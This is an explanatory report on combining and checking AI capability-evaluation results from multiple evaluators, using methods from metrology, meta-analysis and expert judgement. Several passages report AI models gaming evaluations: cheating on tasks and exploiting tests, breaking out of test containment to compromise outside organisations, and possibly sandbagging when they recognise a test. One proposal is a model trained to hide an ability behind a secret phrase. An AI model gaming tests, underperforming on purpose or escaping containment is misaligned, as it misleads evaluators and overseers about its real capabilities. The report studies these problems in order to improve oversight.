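The weighted median, in the second row, would be dangerous to use with evaluators like E and F. It is the value at which half of the total weight has been counted, and the weights are again 1/uᵢ², so an evaluator with 65% of the weight determines the result alone.

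The Laplace distribution in the fourth row has heavier tails than a bell curve, so very large errors are unlikely but not extremely so, and one extreme result has less influence on the combined value. The choice of distribution sometimes hardly matters. When Possolo (2025) applied all three to eleven laboratories' measurements of a liquid's viscosity, the combined values differed by 1 unit, while the standard uncertainty was about 5.

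Metrologists disagree about when to choose the method for combining results. The general rules for international comparisons require the organisers to describe the method beforehand. The CCT Working Group for Key Comparisons argues that this can't work, because nobody knows which statistical model fits until they have the results. Possolo compares choosing in advance to buying shoes without trying them on. But Koepke and colleagues warn that running every method and keeping the answer one likes best would be "statistical malpractice".

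For AI evaluations, where a company's release date may depend on the answer, the second danger seems greater. Evaluators can avoid it without committing to a single method by agreeing in advance on the tests, their thresholds and what to do after each outcome. With three to five evaluators, it would be simpler to agree to use a random-effects model with the small-sample correction, whatever the value of Q. Dixson and colleagues recommend a similar default: assume that a small set of results is inconsistent unless there is evidence that they agree.

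### A real comparison from start to finish

Ten national institutes measured traces of lead in lead-free solder for an international comparison. Nine reported values between 194.2 and 202.4 milligrams per kilogram, but Brazil's INMETRO reported 179 ± 4. The stated margins ranged from ±0.5 at the German institute BAM to ±18.6 at Canada's NRC.

The CCT Working Group's guide is for temperature comparisons, but its first steps would also apply to safety evaluations. The organisers plot the results and ask any laboratory with an unusual result to check its work. The laboratory may correct a slip in arithmetic or copying. If it finds no such error and there is no technical reason to exclude the result, the result stays. This lets the laboratory fix a real mistake without letting it move its result towards the others just because it now knows their values.

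In the solder comparison, the organisers did have a technical criterion. They based the reference value only on the five institutes that had used isotope dilution mass spectrometry methods. The median of their results was 197.2 ± 0.9.

Possolo and colleagues then put all ten results through the Decision Tree, to show what to do when there is no reason to leave any out. The results fail the consistency test, with a Q of about 114 where 9 is expected. INMETRO's result causes most of the excess, but without it Q would still be 20.5 where 8 is expected, which happens by chance less than 1% of the time. The ten results pass the symmetry test but fail the test for a bell shape, so the tree leads to the Laplace model.

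That model gives 197.4 with a standard uncertainty of 1.1, or about ±2.2, and estimates the dark uncertainty at 4.3. The inverse-variance mean of the same data would be 198.2 ± 0.4, with BAM and NIST receiving 83% of the weight. DerSimonian–Laird would give 196.1 ± 1.9, because INMETRO's low value lowers the estimate. The Laplace model reduces INMETRO's influence without excluding it, and its result is very close to the one the organisers reached by selecting results by method.

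The last step is to compare each laboratory's result with the reference value. In the original analysis, the results from BAM and NIST seemed to differ from it by more than their stated uncertainties could explain. Possolo and colleagues consider this judgment unfair, because the full set of results had shown that uncertainties this small were unrealistic for every laboratory. Once they included the dark uncertainty, neither institute's difference was unusually large.

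### Do laboratories scatter around the truth?

Random-effects models assume that the laboratories' errors average out to zero, so that the group is centred on the true value. The CCT Working Group for Key Comparisons makes this a condition for holding a comparison, and asks laboratories to prove their competence elsewhere first. It notes that if all the results are too high, or all are too low, no procedure that relies only on the data can detect this. For the same reason, Dixson and colleagues regard their estimate of dark uncertainty as a lower bound.

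The assumption has failed in practice. The triple point of water is the temperature at which ice, liquid water and vapour can exist together, and until 2019 it defined the unit of temperature, the kelvin. It depends slightly on the mix of hydrogen and oxygen isotopes in the water. When 21 laboratories compared their triple points in 2002–2004, only two had based theirs on the standard reference water according to *CCT-K7.2021* (Peruzzi, Dedyulin and colleagues, 2023), or three according to *From CCT-K7 to CCT-K7.2021* (Dedyulin, Peruzzi and colleagues, 2024). The results formed two clusters, and the laboratories with the right water were in the smaller one. The organisers used the simple average as their reference value and said that it wasn't the best approximation of the true value. A median or a majority vote would have given a value from the larger cluster.

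Laboratories solved this by changing their measurements, not by using a statistical method. In 2005 an official clarification specified which isotopic mix the definition meant, and many laboratories replaced their water samples or corrected for the difference. When 15 laboratories repeated the comparison in 2021, the standard deviation of their results had fallen from 50 to 28 millionths of a kelvin. Q was 8.95, below the expected 14, so there was no sign of dark uncertainty. BIPM's *CCT-K7.2021* confirms that the organisers used the adaptive weighted average, which is the same as the inverse-variance mean when Q is this low.

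Even then, Peruzzi and colleagues saw reason to expect slightly lopsided errors, because impurities and a shortage of heavy isotopes both lower the triple point. Errors can also be lopsided when chemists extract a pollutant from sediment, since they can easily leave some of it behind. Koepke and colleagues also mention blood tests for vitamin D, whose results may be consistently too high or too low depending on the antibody used.

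AI evaluations probably resemble the sediment more than an ideal comparison. Broken tasks, weak prompts and tight token limits mostly lower a model's score, although leaked answers and lenient judges can raise it. The lopsided model in the Decision Tree can describe a long tail of low results, but it can't be used to estimate how far even the best results fall short. If all five evaluators in the conflict case had reported values 10 points lower with the same margins, Q would still be 25.4 and the estimated spread 5.0 points. The DerSimonian–Laird result would be 31.0 ± 5.0, which excludes 38, and the error could not be detected from the five reports.

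## What if the evaluators are wrong in the same direction?

Comparing the reports can't reveal an error that all the evaluators share, such as a 10-point drop in all five values. To see why, suppose evaluator i reports

xᵢ = θ + b + eᵢ,

where θ is the true value, b is the shared error and eᵢ is the evaluator's own error. The difference between two reports is eᵢ − eⱼ, because θ and b cancel out. Cochran's Q, the estimated spread between laboratories and the check for an empty intersection all depend only on these differences and the stated margins, so none of them can detect b. But b shifts the combined result by its full amount, whether we use an intersection, a median or a weighted mean.

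Evaluators A to D would report the same four values if the true rate were 38% and they shared no error, or if it were 47% and a shared error lowered every result by 9 points. Their agreement is evidence against large separate errors, but it doesn't show whether they share one.

### How many independent evaluators is a group worth?

Errors can also be partly shared. Suppose every evaluator's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two evaluators have correlation ρ. The mean of K results then has variance

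σ²(1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K,

compared with σ²/K if the errors were independent. The mean is therefore only as precise as that of

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent evaluators, which is called the effective number. Five evaluators with a correlation of 0.5 count as 5/3, or about 1.7.

Adding evaluators soon helps very little if their errors are correlated. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, point out that as the group grows, the effective number of independent evaluators approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.5, a group of any size counts as at most two independent evaluators. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, had already found that such limits tend to be "remarkably low". *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026)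 notes that the formula for the effective number gives the exact ratio of variances only if all the error variances are equal, so it is only a rough guide when some evaluators are more precise than others.

If the error that evaluators share has standard deviation s and each evaluator's own error has standard deviation o, the correlation between their total errors is ρ = s²/(s² + o²). With 400 attempts per evaluator and a true rate of 38%, o is about 2.4 points, so a shared error of the same size gives a correlation of 0.5. With 2,260 attempts each, o falls to 1 point and the correlation rises to 0.85, which makes five evaluators equivalent to only 1.1 independent ones. The typical error of their mean still falls slightly, from 2.7 to 2.5 points. But nearly all of the remaining error is shared, and neither more attempts nor more evaluators of the same kind will reduce the shared part.

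### Correlations between AI judges

Researchers can't estimate the correlation between evaluators' errors from five reports of one number. They need many questions with trusted answers, so that they can see how often two evaluators get the same question wrong. They have such data for judge models, which many evaluators use to score transcripts.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used nine models from seven families as judges on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had answered each question, and their majority answer counted as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on the same 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time, although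 nine independent judges of this quality would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. Across four data sets, better voting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the group's accuracy and that of independent judges.

More accurate judges aren't necessarily more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten judges based on small open models had an error correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to 3.5 independent judges (their "effective number"). Three frontier judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their effective number was 1.4. Adding five weaker judges to six frontier judges raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, but the larger group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, still slightly below the 93.3% for the three frontier judges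 alone. The effective number measures how much the errors overlap, so a group with a higher number can still be less accurate.

These studies measured errors on individual questions, and the correlation between evaluators' overall success rates could be higher or lower than the correlation they found. The studies apply most directly when several evaluators score with judge models, where choosing judges from different companies gives little protection against shared errors.

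### What do AI evaluators have in common?

Evaluators who use the same tasks share any errors those tasks cause. If the answers to a public test have leaked into a model's training data, everyone who runs the test gets too high a score. Broken tasks lower everyone's score. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends private or newly written tasks where possible, but evaluators who all use the same set of these tasks would still share the errors it causes.

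A shared harness has a similar effect. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, the research organisation Epoch AI found that changing only the harness moved scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking. Evaluators with different harnesses would notice gaps this large, but if they all used the weakest one, they would agree on a score up to 15 points too low.

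OpenAI now asks outside evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its coding agent, and advises them on how to bring out the models' full abilities. This probably raises scores that would otherwise be too low, and it makes results easier to compare. But it also makes the evaluators depend on the same software and advice, so a flaw in either could skew all their results in the same direction. Evaluators can limit this risk by also running their own harness and reporting both results.

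Developers may even share a contractor. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during hacking tests with one company, Irregular. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* adds that Irregular lists Google as a customer. Irregular later traced its customers' disclosures to a single issue in one test scenario, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. These reports show that one mistake can affect tests of three developers' models at once, although the mistake they describe was a failure to contain the models, and they don't show that any scores were wrong.

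Ghanem and Al-Bander use a model from reliability engineering to describe shared components. We can apply it to five evaluators looking for the same dangerous capability. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a fault in their common harness makes all of them miss it, and that otherwise each misses it independently 20% of the time. A single evaluator then misses it 28% of the time, and two both miss it 13.6% of the time. All five miss it 10.03% of the time, and adding more evaluators with the same harness cannot bring this below 10%.

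Evaluators with nothing in common can still make correlated errors. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programs, written independently from one specification, failed together far more often than expected by chance. Theorists later explained that this can happen without any shared code because some inputs are hard for every programmer. Similarly, five evaluators working separately might all miss the one prompt that brings out a capability.

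### Weak elicitation and test recognition

Weak elicitation is probably the most important shared error, because it nearly always lowers the result. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. With a better harness, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several attempts.

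*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) describes a case with two evaluators. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for its model Sonnet 3.6, while METR had earlier got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic said the scores weren't directly comparable, so elicitation may not explain the whole gap. Still, nobody would have noticed a gap if METR had used Anthropic's set-up.

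Low token budgets can cause the same problem. OpenAI cites an AISI test in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 in a situation where high scores might lead to retraining or block the model's release. According to OpenAI, the model still answered correctly, but its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of test awareness in 52% of the samples, compared with none in the control condition. This isn't evidence that GPT-5.5 hid its abilities. But if a model did hold back whenever it recognised a test, every evaluator whose tests it recognised would underestimate its abilities.

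### What if nobody knows the correlation?

Engineers who combine position estimates from several vehicles have a similar problem. Two vehicles may have used some of the same data, and nobody has kept track of which. Julier and Uhlmann's covariance intersection gives a safe result in this situation. For two reports x₁ and x₂ with variances V₁ and V₂, it chooses a number ω between 0 and 1 and calculates

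1/V = ω/V₁ + (1 − ω)/V₂, and x = V(ωx₁/V₁ + (1 − ω)x₂/V₂).

The inverse-variance mean instead uses 1/V = 1/V₁ + 1/V₂, which counts both reports in full. If both variances are 1, it gives a combined variance of 0.5. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) notes that this reduction would be unjustified if the two reports were copies of the same error. Covariance intersection keeps the variance at 1.

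We can see why the method is safe by writing x as a weighted average, with weight a = Vω/V₁ on the first report and 1 − a on the second. The formula for V then becomes

V = aV₁ + (1 − a)V₂.

The variance of a weighted average is never larger than the weighted average of the variances, whatever the correlation, so V is always large enough.

This form also shows why the method just selects the narrower report when there is only one number to estimate. An average of V₁ and V₂ is smallest when all the weight is on the smaller one. *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024) gives the example of variances 1 and 4, where the best choice is ω = 1 and the second report has no effect. With several quantities, combining the reports can help, because one may be precise where the other is vague.

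In the conflict case, covariance intersection returns E's report, 47 ± 2, and gives the other four no weight. Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues warn in *Analysis of Set-theoretic and Stochastic Models for Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that a single outlier with a small variance can override many sources with larger variances, but they also show that no smaller variance would be safe for every correlation. For B and E, whose standard uncertainties are 2.5 points and 1 point, the worst correlation is 0.4. At that correlation, the best weight on B's report is zero, so it adds nothing to E's.

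The guarantee also requires each stated variance to be large enough, as Forsling and colleagues stress. Covariance intersection protects against unknown correlation between errors, but not against false bounds. In the false-agreement case, it returns F's 42 ± 2, which excludes the true rate of 38%.

### The conflict case with a true rate of 47%

So far, the true rate in the conflict case has been 38% and E has been wrong. Suppose instead that the true rate is 47%. E used a good harness and a large token budget, while A, B, C and D used weaker set-ups and fell short by 7, 11, 5 and 8 points. E's value is exactly right. C's interval, [36, 48], contains the true rate, but A's, B's and D's do not.

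The fault-tolerant rule with f = 1 still returns [36, 41], now 6 points too low, and still identifies E's interval as the false one. The proof behind the rule is still valid, but it only covers cases with at most one false bound, and there are now three. With f = 2, the result is [34, 46], which also misses 47. The majority vote misses too, and the random-effects results miss by a point or less. The linear pool and the envelope contain 47, but only because they are wide enough to include almost everything the evaluators reported.

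A better rule for combining the five reports can't solve this problem. The reports are identical whether the true rate is 38% or 47%, so any given rule gives the same answer in both cases. Determining which rate is correct requires information from outside the reports.

The usual reason for siding with A to D is that one error is more likely than three. If each evaluator independently has a 5% chance of stating a false bound, then a false bound from only E is about 360 times as likely as false bounds from only A, B and D. But a single shared cause, such as a token limit that they copied from the same guide, could make all three bounds false. If there is a 5% chance of such a cause, the two explanations are about equally likely. A majority is therefore much weaker evidence when its members work in similar ways.

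We could allow for a shared shortfall by raising every upper end by a few points before applying the fault-tolerant rule. In the conflict case, an allowance of 3 points gives [36, 47], which contains the true rate in both versions of the example. The reports contain no information about how large the allowance should be, so we have to estimate it from experience with elicitation, such as how much scores rose when evaluators improved their harnesses.

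### When a test shows only what a model can at least do

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can establish lower but not upper bounds on what a model can do, because nobody can prove that a better set-up doesn't exist. OpenAI similarly recommends that evaluators describe a result as a lower bound if performance is still improving after they have done as much elicitation as they can.

The target is then the highest success rate that any realistic set-up would bring out, rather than the rate with one fixed set-up. No evaluator's rate can be higher than this, so the lower ends of the intervals are still valid lower bounds, but the upper ends no longer limit the answer. B's 36 ± 5 means that the model can succeed at least 31% of the time, which is consistent with E's 47 ± 2.

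The lower bounds in the conflict case are 34%, 31%, 36%, 34% and 45%. If all of them are true, their intersection is "at least 45%", the highest of the five. If one may be false, we can only conclude that the rate is at least 36%, the second highest. In general, if at most f bounds are false, at least one of the f + 1 highest must be true, so the rate is at least the (f + 1)th highest.

One-sided bounds never produce an empty intersection, because a high enough rate satisfies all of them. This removes the conflict between E and the others, along with the warning it provides. If E had reported 80 ± 2 because of a scoring mistake, the result would be "at least 78%", and nothing would reveal the mistake.

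### Should we trust the highest result?

There is a good argument for using the highest score. Weak prompts, small budgets, broken tasks and refusals all lower scores, so the evaluator with the highest score may have avoided more of these problems. If one evaluator gets the model to do a task, the model can do it, and four failed attempts by others show only that those evaluators didn't bring out the capability. Attackers will also look for the set-up that works best, so an average over weaker ones would underestimate the risk of misuse.

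However, the highest result is also the most likely to have been raised by luck. If five evaluators each made 400 attempts with the same set-up and a true rate of 38%, the highest of their values would average almost 41%. *Intersection Bounds* (Chernozhukov, Lee and Rosen, 2009) describes the same bias when economists take the highest of several estimated lower bounds. The paper corrects for it by subtracting a suitable multiple of the standard error from each estimate before taking the highest. For five evaluators and a 2.5% risk that the bound is too high, a simple version of this correction lowers E's bound from 45% to 44.4%. The change is small because the correction deals only with sampling error.

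Cheating and leaked answers can raise a score much further. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. OpenAI reports that the estimate fell to about 6 hours after people reviewed the successes and stopped counting those that came from exploiting the test. Models also differ greatly in how often they cheat. In 25 scenarios by the testing company Gray Swan, the rate ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*.

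Requiring a second evaluator to confirm a high score guards against one evaluator's mistake. It doesn't help if both evaluators used tasks whose answers had leaked, since both scores would be too high. The requirement can also discard a correct result, as happens with f = 1 when only E has found a set-up that works.

### Which rule leads to the right decision?

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model with a success rate above 43%. The table shows the results for the conflict case if the developer applies the safeguards whenever any part of the combined range is above that threshold.

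| Rule | Result | Safeguards? | If the true rate is 38% | If the true rate is 47% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-tolerant rule, f = 1 | [36, 41] | no | correct | dangerous mistake |
| The same, with a 3-point allowance for shared shortfall | [36, 47] | yes | unnecessary | correct |
| Highest lower bound | at least 45 | yes | unnecessary | correct |
| Second-highest lower bound | at least 36 | yes | unnecessary | correct |

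The last two rows lead to the same decision for different reasons. "At least 45%" shows that the rate is above the threshold if every lower bound is true. "At least 36%" doesn't show whether the rate is above the threshold, so the safeguards apply only because the developer has promised to act when in doubt. If the developer had promised to act only on proof that the rate is above 43%, the second-highest lower bound would not trigger the safeguards despite a true rate of 47%.

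Lower bounds alone cannot show that a model is below a threshold. Even if all five evaluators reported 5 ± 2, the result would only be "at least 3%", and the safeguards would still apply. A developer who wants to release a model without the safeguards needs an upper bound, which requires an argument about how much the evaluators could have underestimated the model. In the conflict case, that argument would have to be very precise, because with an allowance of just 1 point, D's interval meets E's at 45% and the fault-tolerant result grows from [36, 41] to [36, 45].

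The decision also depends on how bad each mistake would be. If applying unnecessary safeguards causes a loss of c and omitting necessary ones causes a loss of h, it is better to apply safeguards whenever the probability that the rate is above 43% exceeds c/(c + h). If h is nine times c, this threshold is 10%. The fault-tolerant result, [36, 41], doesn't justify a probability below 10% unless the developer has good reason to think that A to D didn't share a shortfall.

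Reading E's transcripts could change the decision more than collecting another report from an evaluator who works like A to D. If reviewers found that a tenth of E's successes came from cheating and counted them as failures, E's result would fall from 47% to about 42%, just below the threshold. If they found no cheating, the other four evaluators could try E's set-up and see whether their own results rise.

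## How can an evaluator's stated bounds be checked?

The five reports in the conflict case don't show whether E or the other evaluators are wrong. Knowing how often each evaluator's past intervals contained the true value would help, but finding this out requires cases where the true value is known. Measurement laboratories create such cases on purpose through proficiency testing.

### Measuring something with a known value

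In a proficiency test, an organiser sends the same material to many laboratories, which measure it without supervision. The organiser then judges the results by criteria set beforehand, according to the entry *proficiency testing* in the IUPAC Gold Book, a standard dictionary of chemistry. *Data Analysis for Proficiency Testing* (2020) says that accredited laboratories should take part in such programmes to assure the quality of their results.

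*Treatment of bimodality in proficiency test of pH in bioethanol matrix* (2014) describes a test in which 19 laboratories measured the acidity of a biofuel, each free to use its own procedure. The organisers had a reference value for the pH, 6.68 ± 0.19. They gave each laboratory a z-score, which is its error divided by a standard deviation chosen for the test, in this case that of the laboratories' own results. Eurachem's leaflet for laboratories, *Understanding PT performance assessment*, says z-scores are usually interpreted as satisfactory up to 2 in either direction, unsatisfactory at 3 or more, and a warning in between.

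Calculating the standard deviation from the participants' results can hide a large error. In the conflict case, the five reported values have a standard deviation of 4.1 points, so E's error of 9 points gives a z-score of 2.2, which is only a warning. But E's error inflated that standard deviation. The other four values have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, which would give E a z-score of 3.6. With few participants, the standard deviation is also uncertain. *A joint error metric for scoring CFD against wind tunnel data* (2026) applies ISO 13528, the international standard for the statistics of proficiency tests, to airflow simulations. It notes that the standard permits a standard deviation calculated from the participants' results, but that criteria set independently of the participants generally have advantages.

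A z-score doesn't use the margin that a laboratory states, so it can't show whether that margin is too small. The Eₙ score does:

Eₙ = (x − x_ref) / √(U² + U_ref²),

where x is the laboratory's value, x_ref is the reference value, and U and U_ref are their expanded uncertainties, meaning margins with about 95% coverage. A laboratory passes if Eₙ is between −1 and 1.

Suppose the evaluators had tested a model with a known success rate of 38 ± 1%. A's score would be 2/√(36 + 1), or 0.3, and E's would be 9/√(4 + 1), or 4.0, so E would fail. F would also fail, with a score of 1.8, although neither plain intersection nor Cochran's Q revealed its error. This check works only if the reference value is precise, since F would pass with a reference margin above about 3.5 points.

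When an evaluator fails the Eₙ test, its value may be wrong, its stated margin may be wrong, or both. Eurachem makes the same point about laboratories that fail the closely related zeta score, which uses standard uncertainties. E would have passed with the same value of 47% if it had stated a margin of ±9. A single failure may also be bad luck, since correct 95% margins fail the test about 5% of the time.

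Passing is weak evidence too, because Eₙ doesn't penalise wide margins. An evaluator who always stated ±50 points would almost never fail. *Extensive Comparison between INRIM and a Secondary Calibration Laboratory* (2015) compared a laboratory with Italy's national metrology institute and found that the average size of Eₙ was 0.3 for direct-current voltage and resistance and 0.2 for other electrical quantities. The average would be about 0.4 if the margins had exactly 95% coverage and the errors followed a bell curve, so the margins may have been somewhat too wide.

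### A score that rewards honest margins

The interval score, which Taylor and Taylor used for the epidemic forecasts, penalises both kinds of mistake. For an interval [l, u] that claims coverage of 1 − α, the score is

(u − l) + (2/α) × the distance from the true value to the interval,

and lower is better. At the 95% level, 2/α is 40. The table uses a true value of exactly 38 for the interval score and a reference of 38 ± 1 for Eₙ.

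| Evaluator | Interval | Eₙ | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | [34, 46] | 0.3 | 12 |
| B | [31, 41] | −0.4 | 10 |
| C | [36, 48] | 0.7 | 12 |
| D | [34, 44] | 0.2 | 10 |
| E | [45, 49] | 4.0 | 4 + 40 × 7 = 284 |
| F | [40, 44] | 1.8 | 4 + 40 × 2 = 84 |

The score rewards honest margins. If an evaluator widens an interval by a tenth of a point at each end, the width always grows by 0.2, and the penalty falls by 4 whenever the interval misses. If the interval misses 5% of the time, the average reduction in the penalty is 5% of 4, or 0.2, which exactly cancels the added width. Evaluators can therefore improve their average score by widening intervals that miss more than 5% of the time and narrowing those that miss less often.

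Suppose an evaluator's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 points, so the correct 95% margin is ±5.9. The average score is 14.0 if the evaluator states that margin, 26.6 if it states half of it, and 23.5 if it states twice it.

*Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (Hofer and Held, 2022) uses the score to compare eleven ways of calculating an interval for a success rate. The normal approximation, which gave 0 ± 0 after ten failures in an earlier example, had the worst average score. When all true rates counted equally, the Wilson interval, which never extends below 0 or above 100%, was among the best. Hofer and Held caution that statisticians developed the score for forecasts and that its use for confidence intervals needs more theoretical justification.

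Plain intersection creates the opposite incentive, because a very narrow interval can determine the result almost by itself. If F had reported the same value with a more realistic ±5, the intersection in the false-agreement case would have been [37, 41] instead of [40, 41] and would have contained the true rate. F's interval score would have been 10 instead of 84. Unless someone scores their intervals, evaluators have a reason to understate their margins if they want to influence the combined result or if their clients take a small margin as a sign of quality.

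Scoring evaluators helps only if they care about their scores, for example because future contracts depend on them. It also doesn't remove other motives, so an evaluator whose client wants a low number may still accept an occasional bad score, especially if nobody ever learns the true value.

### How many tests does a track record need?

Even with known reference values, distinguishing a good evaluator from a mediocre one takes many tests. Suppose we distrust any evaluator whose 95% intervals miss three or more times in ten independent tests. An evaluator with true 95% coverage would fail this check about 1% of the time. But an evaluator with 80% coverage, whose intervals miss four times as often as claimed, would fail it only 32% of the time. Coverage this low is realistic, since a 3-point scatter between set-ups reduced the coverage of a 400-attempt interval to 78%.

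A perfect record isn't conclusive either. An evaluator with 95% coverage would have no misses in ten tests 60% of the time, and one with 80% coverage would 11% of the time. If we initially thought these two levels equally likely, a perfect record would reduce the probability of 80% coverage from 50% to about 15%.

With fifty tests and a limit of six misses, the check would catch an evaluator with 80% coverage about 90% of the time and wrongly reject a good one about 1% of the time. We can also use the size of the errors by dividing each one by its stated standard uncertainty, squaring the results and adding them up. With ten tests, this method would catch the 80% evaluator about 45% of the time at the same 1% risk of a false alarm, assuming normally distributed errors and precise reference values. Large errors take far fewer tests to detect, and a single test would be enough to expose an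 error like E's.

Testing one model on fifty sets of tasks does not give fifty independent tests, because a single fault, such as a harness that cuts off the model's reasoning, may lower all fifty results. Old results may also be weak evidence about an evaluator who has since changed the harness or started testing a very different kind of model.

### Giving more weight to evaluators with better records

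Roger Cooke's Classical Model combines the judgements of human experts using their track records. The experts answer the questions of interest along with calibration questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives a central estimate and a range, usually as percentiles.

The method scores each expert on statistical accuracy and informativeness. The accuracy score is a p-value, which is close to zero if, say, seven of ten true answers fall outside the expert's 90% ranges. The informativeness score is higher for narrower distributions. Each expert's weight is based on the product of the two scores, and experts below a chosen level of accuracy get no weight. The organisers then combine the experts' distributions in a weighted linear pool. Evaluators' scores could be used in the same way to weight their votes.

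In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) examined 33 studies, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 calibration questions. Colson and Cooke (2018) report in *Expert elicitation* that fewer than a third of the experts in these studies were statistically accurate.

Robert Clemen raised the main objection, asking whether the weights still helped on questions that hadn't been used to set them. He removed one question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Colson and Cooke instead set the weights on 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights had a better combined score than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies.

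Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended this to 49 studies, and performance weights outperformed equal weights in 42. They did so because their ranges were narrower, even though their statistical accuracy on the test questions was lower, averaging 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly accurate forecaster would average 0.5. Equal weights could still be the better choice for a safety decision, where missing the true value may do far more harm than a wide range.

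The improvement in the central estimates was also modest. Based on the figures Cooke and colleagues report, the typical error was about 13% larger with equal weights than with performance weights.

Other critics suspected that differences between experts came from luck rather than lasting skill. Cooke and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling answers among the experts in each panel. The real panels differed from the shuffled ones far more than chance could explain, so at least some of the differences in skill persisted from question to question. Cooke invented the method and co-wrote these validation studies, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

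Performance weighting had the largest advantage when one expert received all the weight. With three to five AI evaluators, giving one all the weight would remove the protection of having several. Because ten reference tests distinguish evaluators poorly, it seems safer to use their records to exclude or down-weight those with gross errors than to rely only on the evaluator with the best record.

### What could serve as a reference for AI evaluators?

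The simplest reference is a frozen model that everyone tests on the same tasks. An organiser could estimate its success rate by running many attempts with one agreed set-up. A margin of ±1 point around a rate of 38% requires about 9,050 independent attempts, 11 to 12 times as many as one Intercode run in the joint agent test. The evaluators would then report their own intervals without knowing the reference value.

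Besides freezing the model, the evaluators would need to use the same copy and check how it runs. *Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. One reason is quantisation, which stores the model's internal numbers less precisely to save memory. Even with these precautions, a weak set-up could produce a reference value that is too low, and evaluators who copied that set-up would all pass.

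A model with a planted ability could reveal this kind of shared shortfall. For example, a developer might train a model to solve certain tasks only when the prompt contains a secret phrase. The success rate with the phrase would be the reference value, and evaluators who don't know the phrase would try to bring out the ability in other ways. Their shortfalls would help us decide how much to raise the upper ends of their intervals in real tests. Shortfalls in real tests might be different, though, because an ability that a developer has hidden may be harder or easier to bring out than one that evaluators miss because of a poor harness.

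Evaluators can check the scoring step with much less work by scoring the same transcripts. They must use different scorers, because a judge model like Im's tends to repeat its own errors. The Network's guide recommends keeping the task logs and the judge's logs, comparing judge models' scores with human scores on a representative sample, and possibly measuring agreement between several judges.

It also suggests prediction-powered inference, which uses the human scores to correct the automated average. In Im's study, the judge passed about 96% of the episodes. Going by the human labels, it wrongly passed 40% and wrongly failed 2%, so the corrected rate is 96 − 40 + 2, or 58%. If the 120 labelled episodes were a simple random sample, the correction alone would have a margin of error of about ±9 points.

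Sequestered test sets, which a custodian keeps secret from developers, help to detect leaked answers. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), proposes withholding part of each test set and giving it to an impartial third party. If a model does much better on the public part than on comparable hidden tasks, the public answers may have leaked. To check an evaluator's margin, the custodian also needs a trusted reference result for the model.

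Whatever the reference is, evaluators may take special care if they know they are being tested. An organiser could mix reference models into ordinary work without identifying them, provided the evaluators can't recognise them from the models' answers.

### Checking evaluators against each other

Disagreements between evaluators can set a minimum on their error even without known correct answers. Im's judge and the benchmark's own scoring gave different verdicts on 43.8% of the episodes. If each episode has one right verdict, exactly one method was wrong each time they disagreed. Their error rates therefore add up to at least 43.8%, so at least one method was wrong on 21.9% or more of the episodes. The error rates later measured against human labels were about 42% and 18%.

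To estimate each scorer's error rate, we need a further assumption. If two scorers have error rates e₁ and e₂ and are both wrong on a share e₁₂ of the transcripts, they agree on a share

a = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂.

If their errors are independent, e₁₂ is e₁e₂, and the equation becomes

2a − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂).

Three scorers give three such equations for three unknown error rates. For example, if the pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of the transcripts, error rates of 10%, 20% and 30% solve the equations. Error rates of 90%, 80% and 70% solve them too, so we also have to assume that the scorers are usually right.

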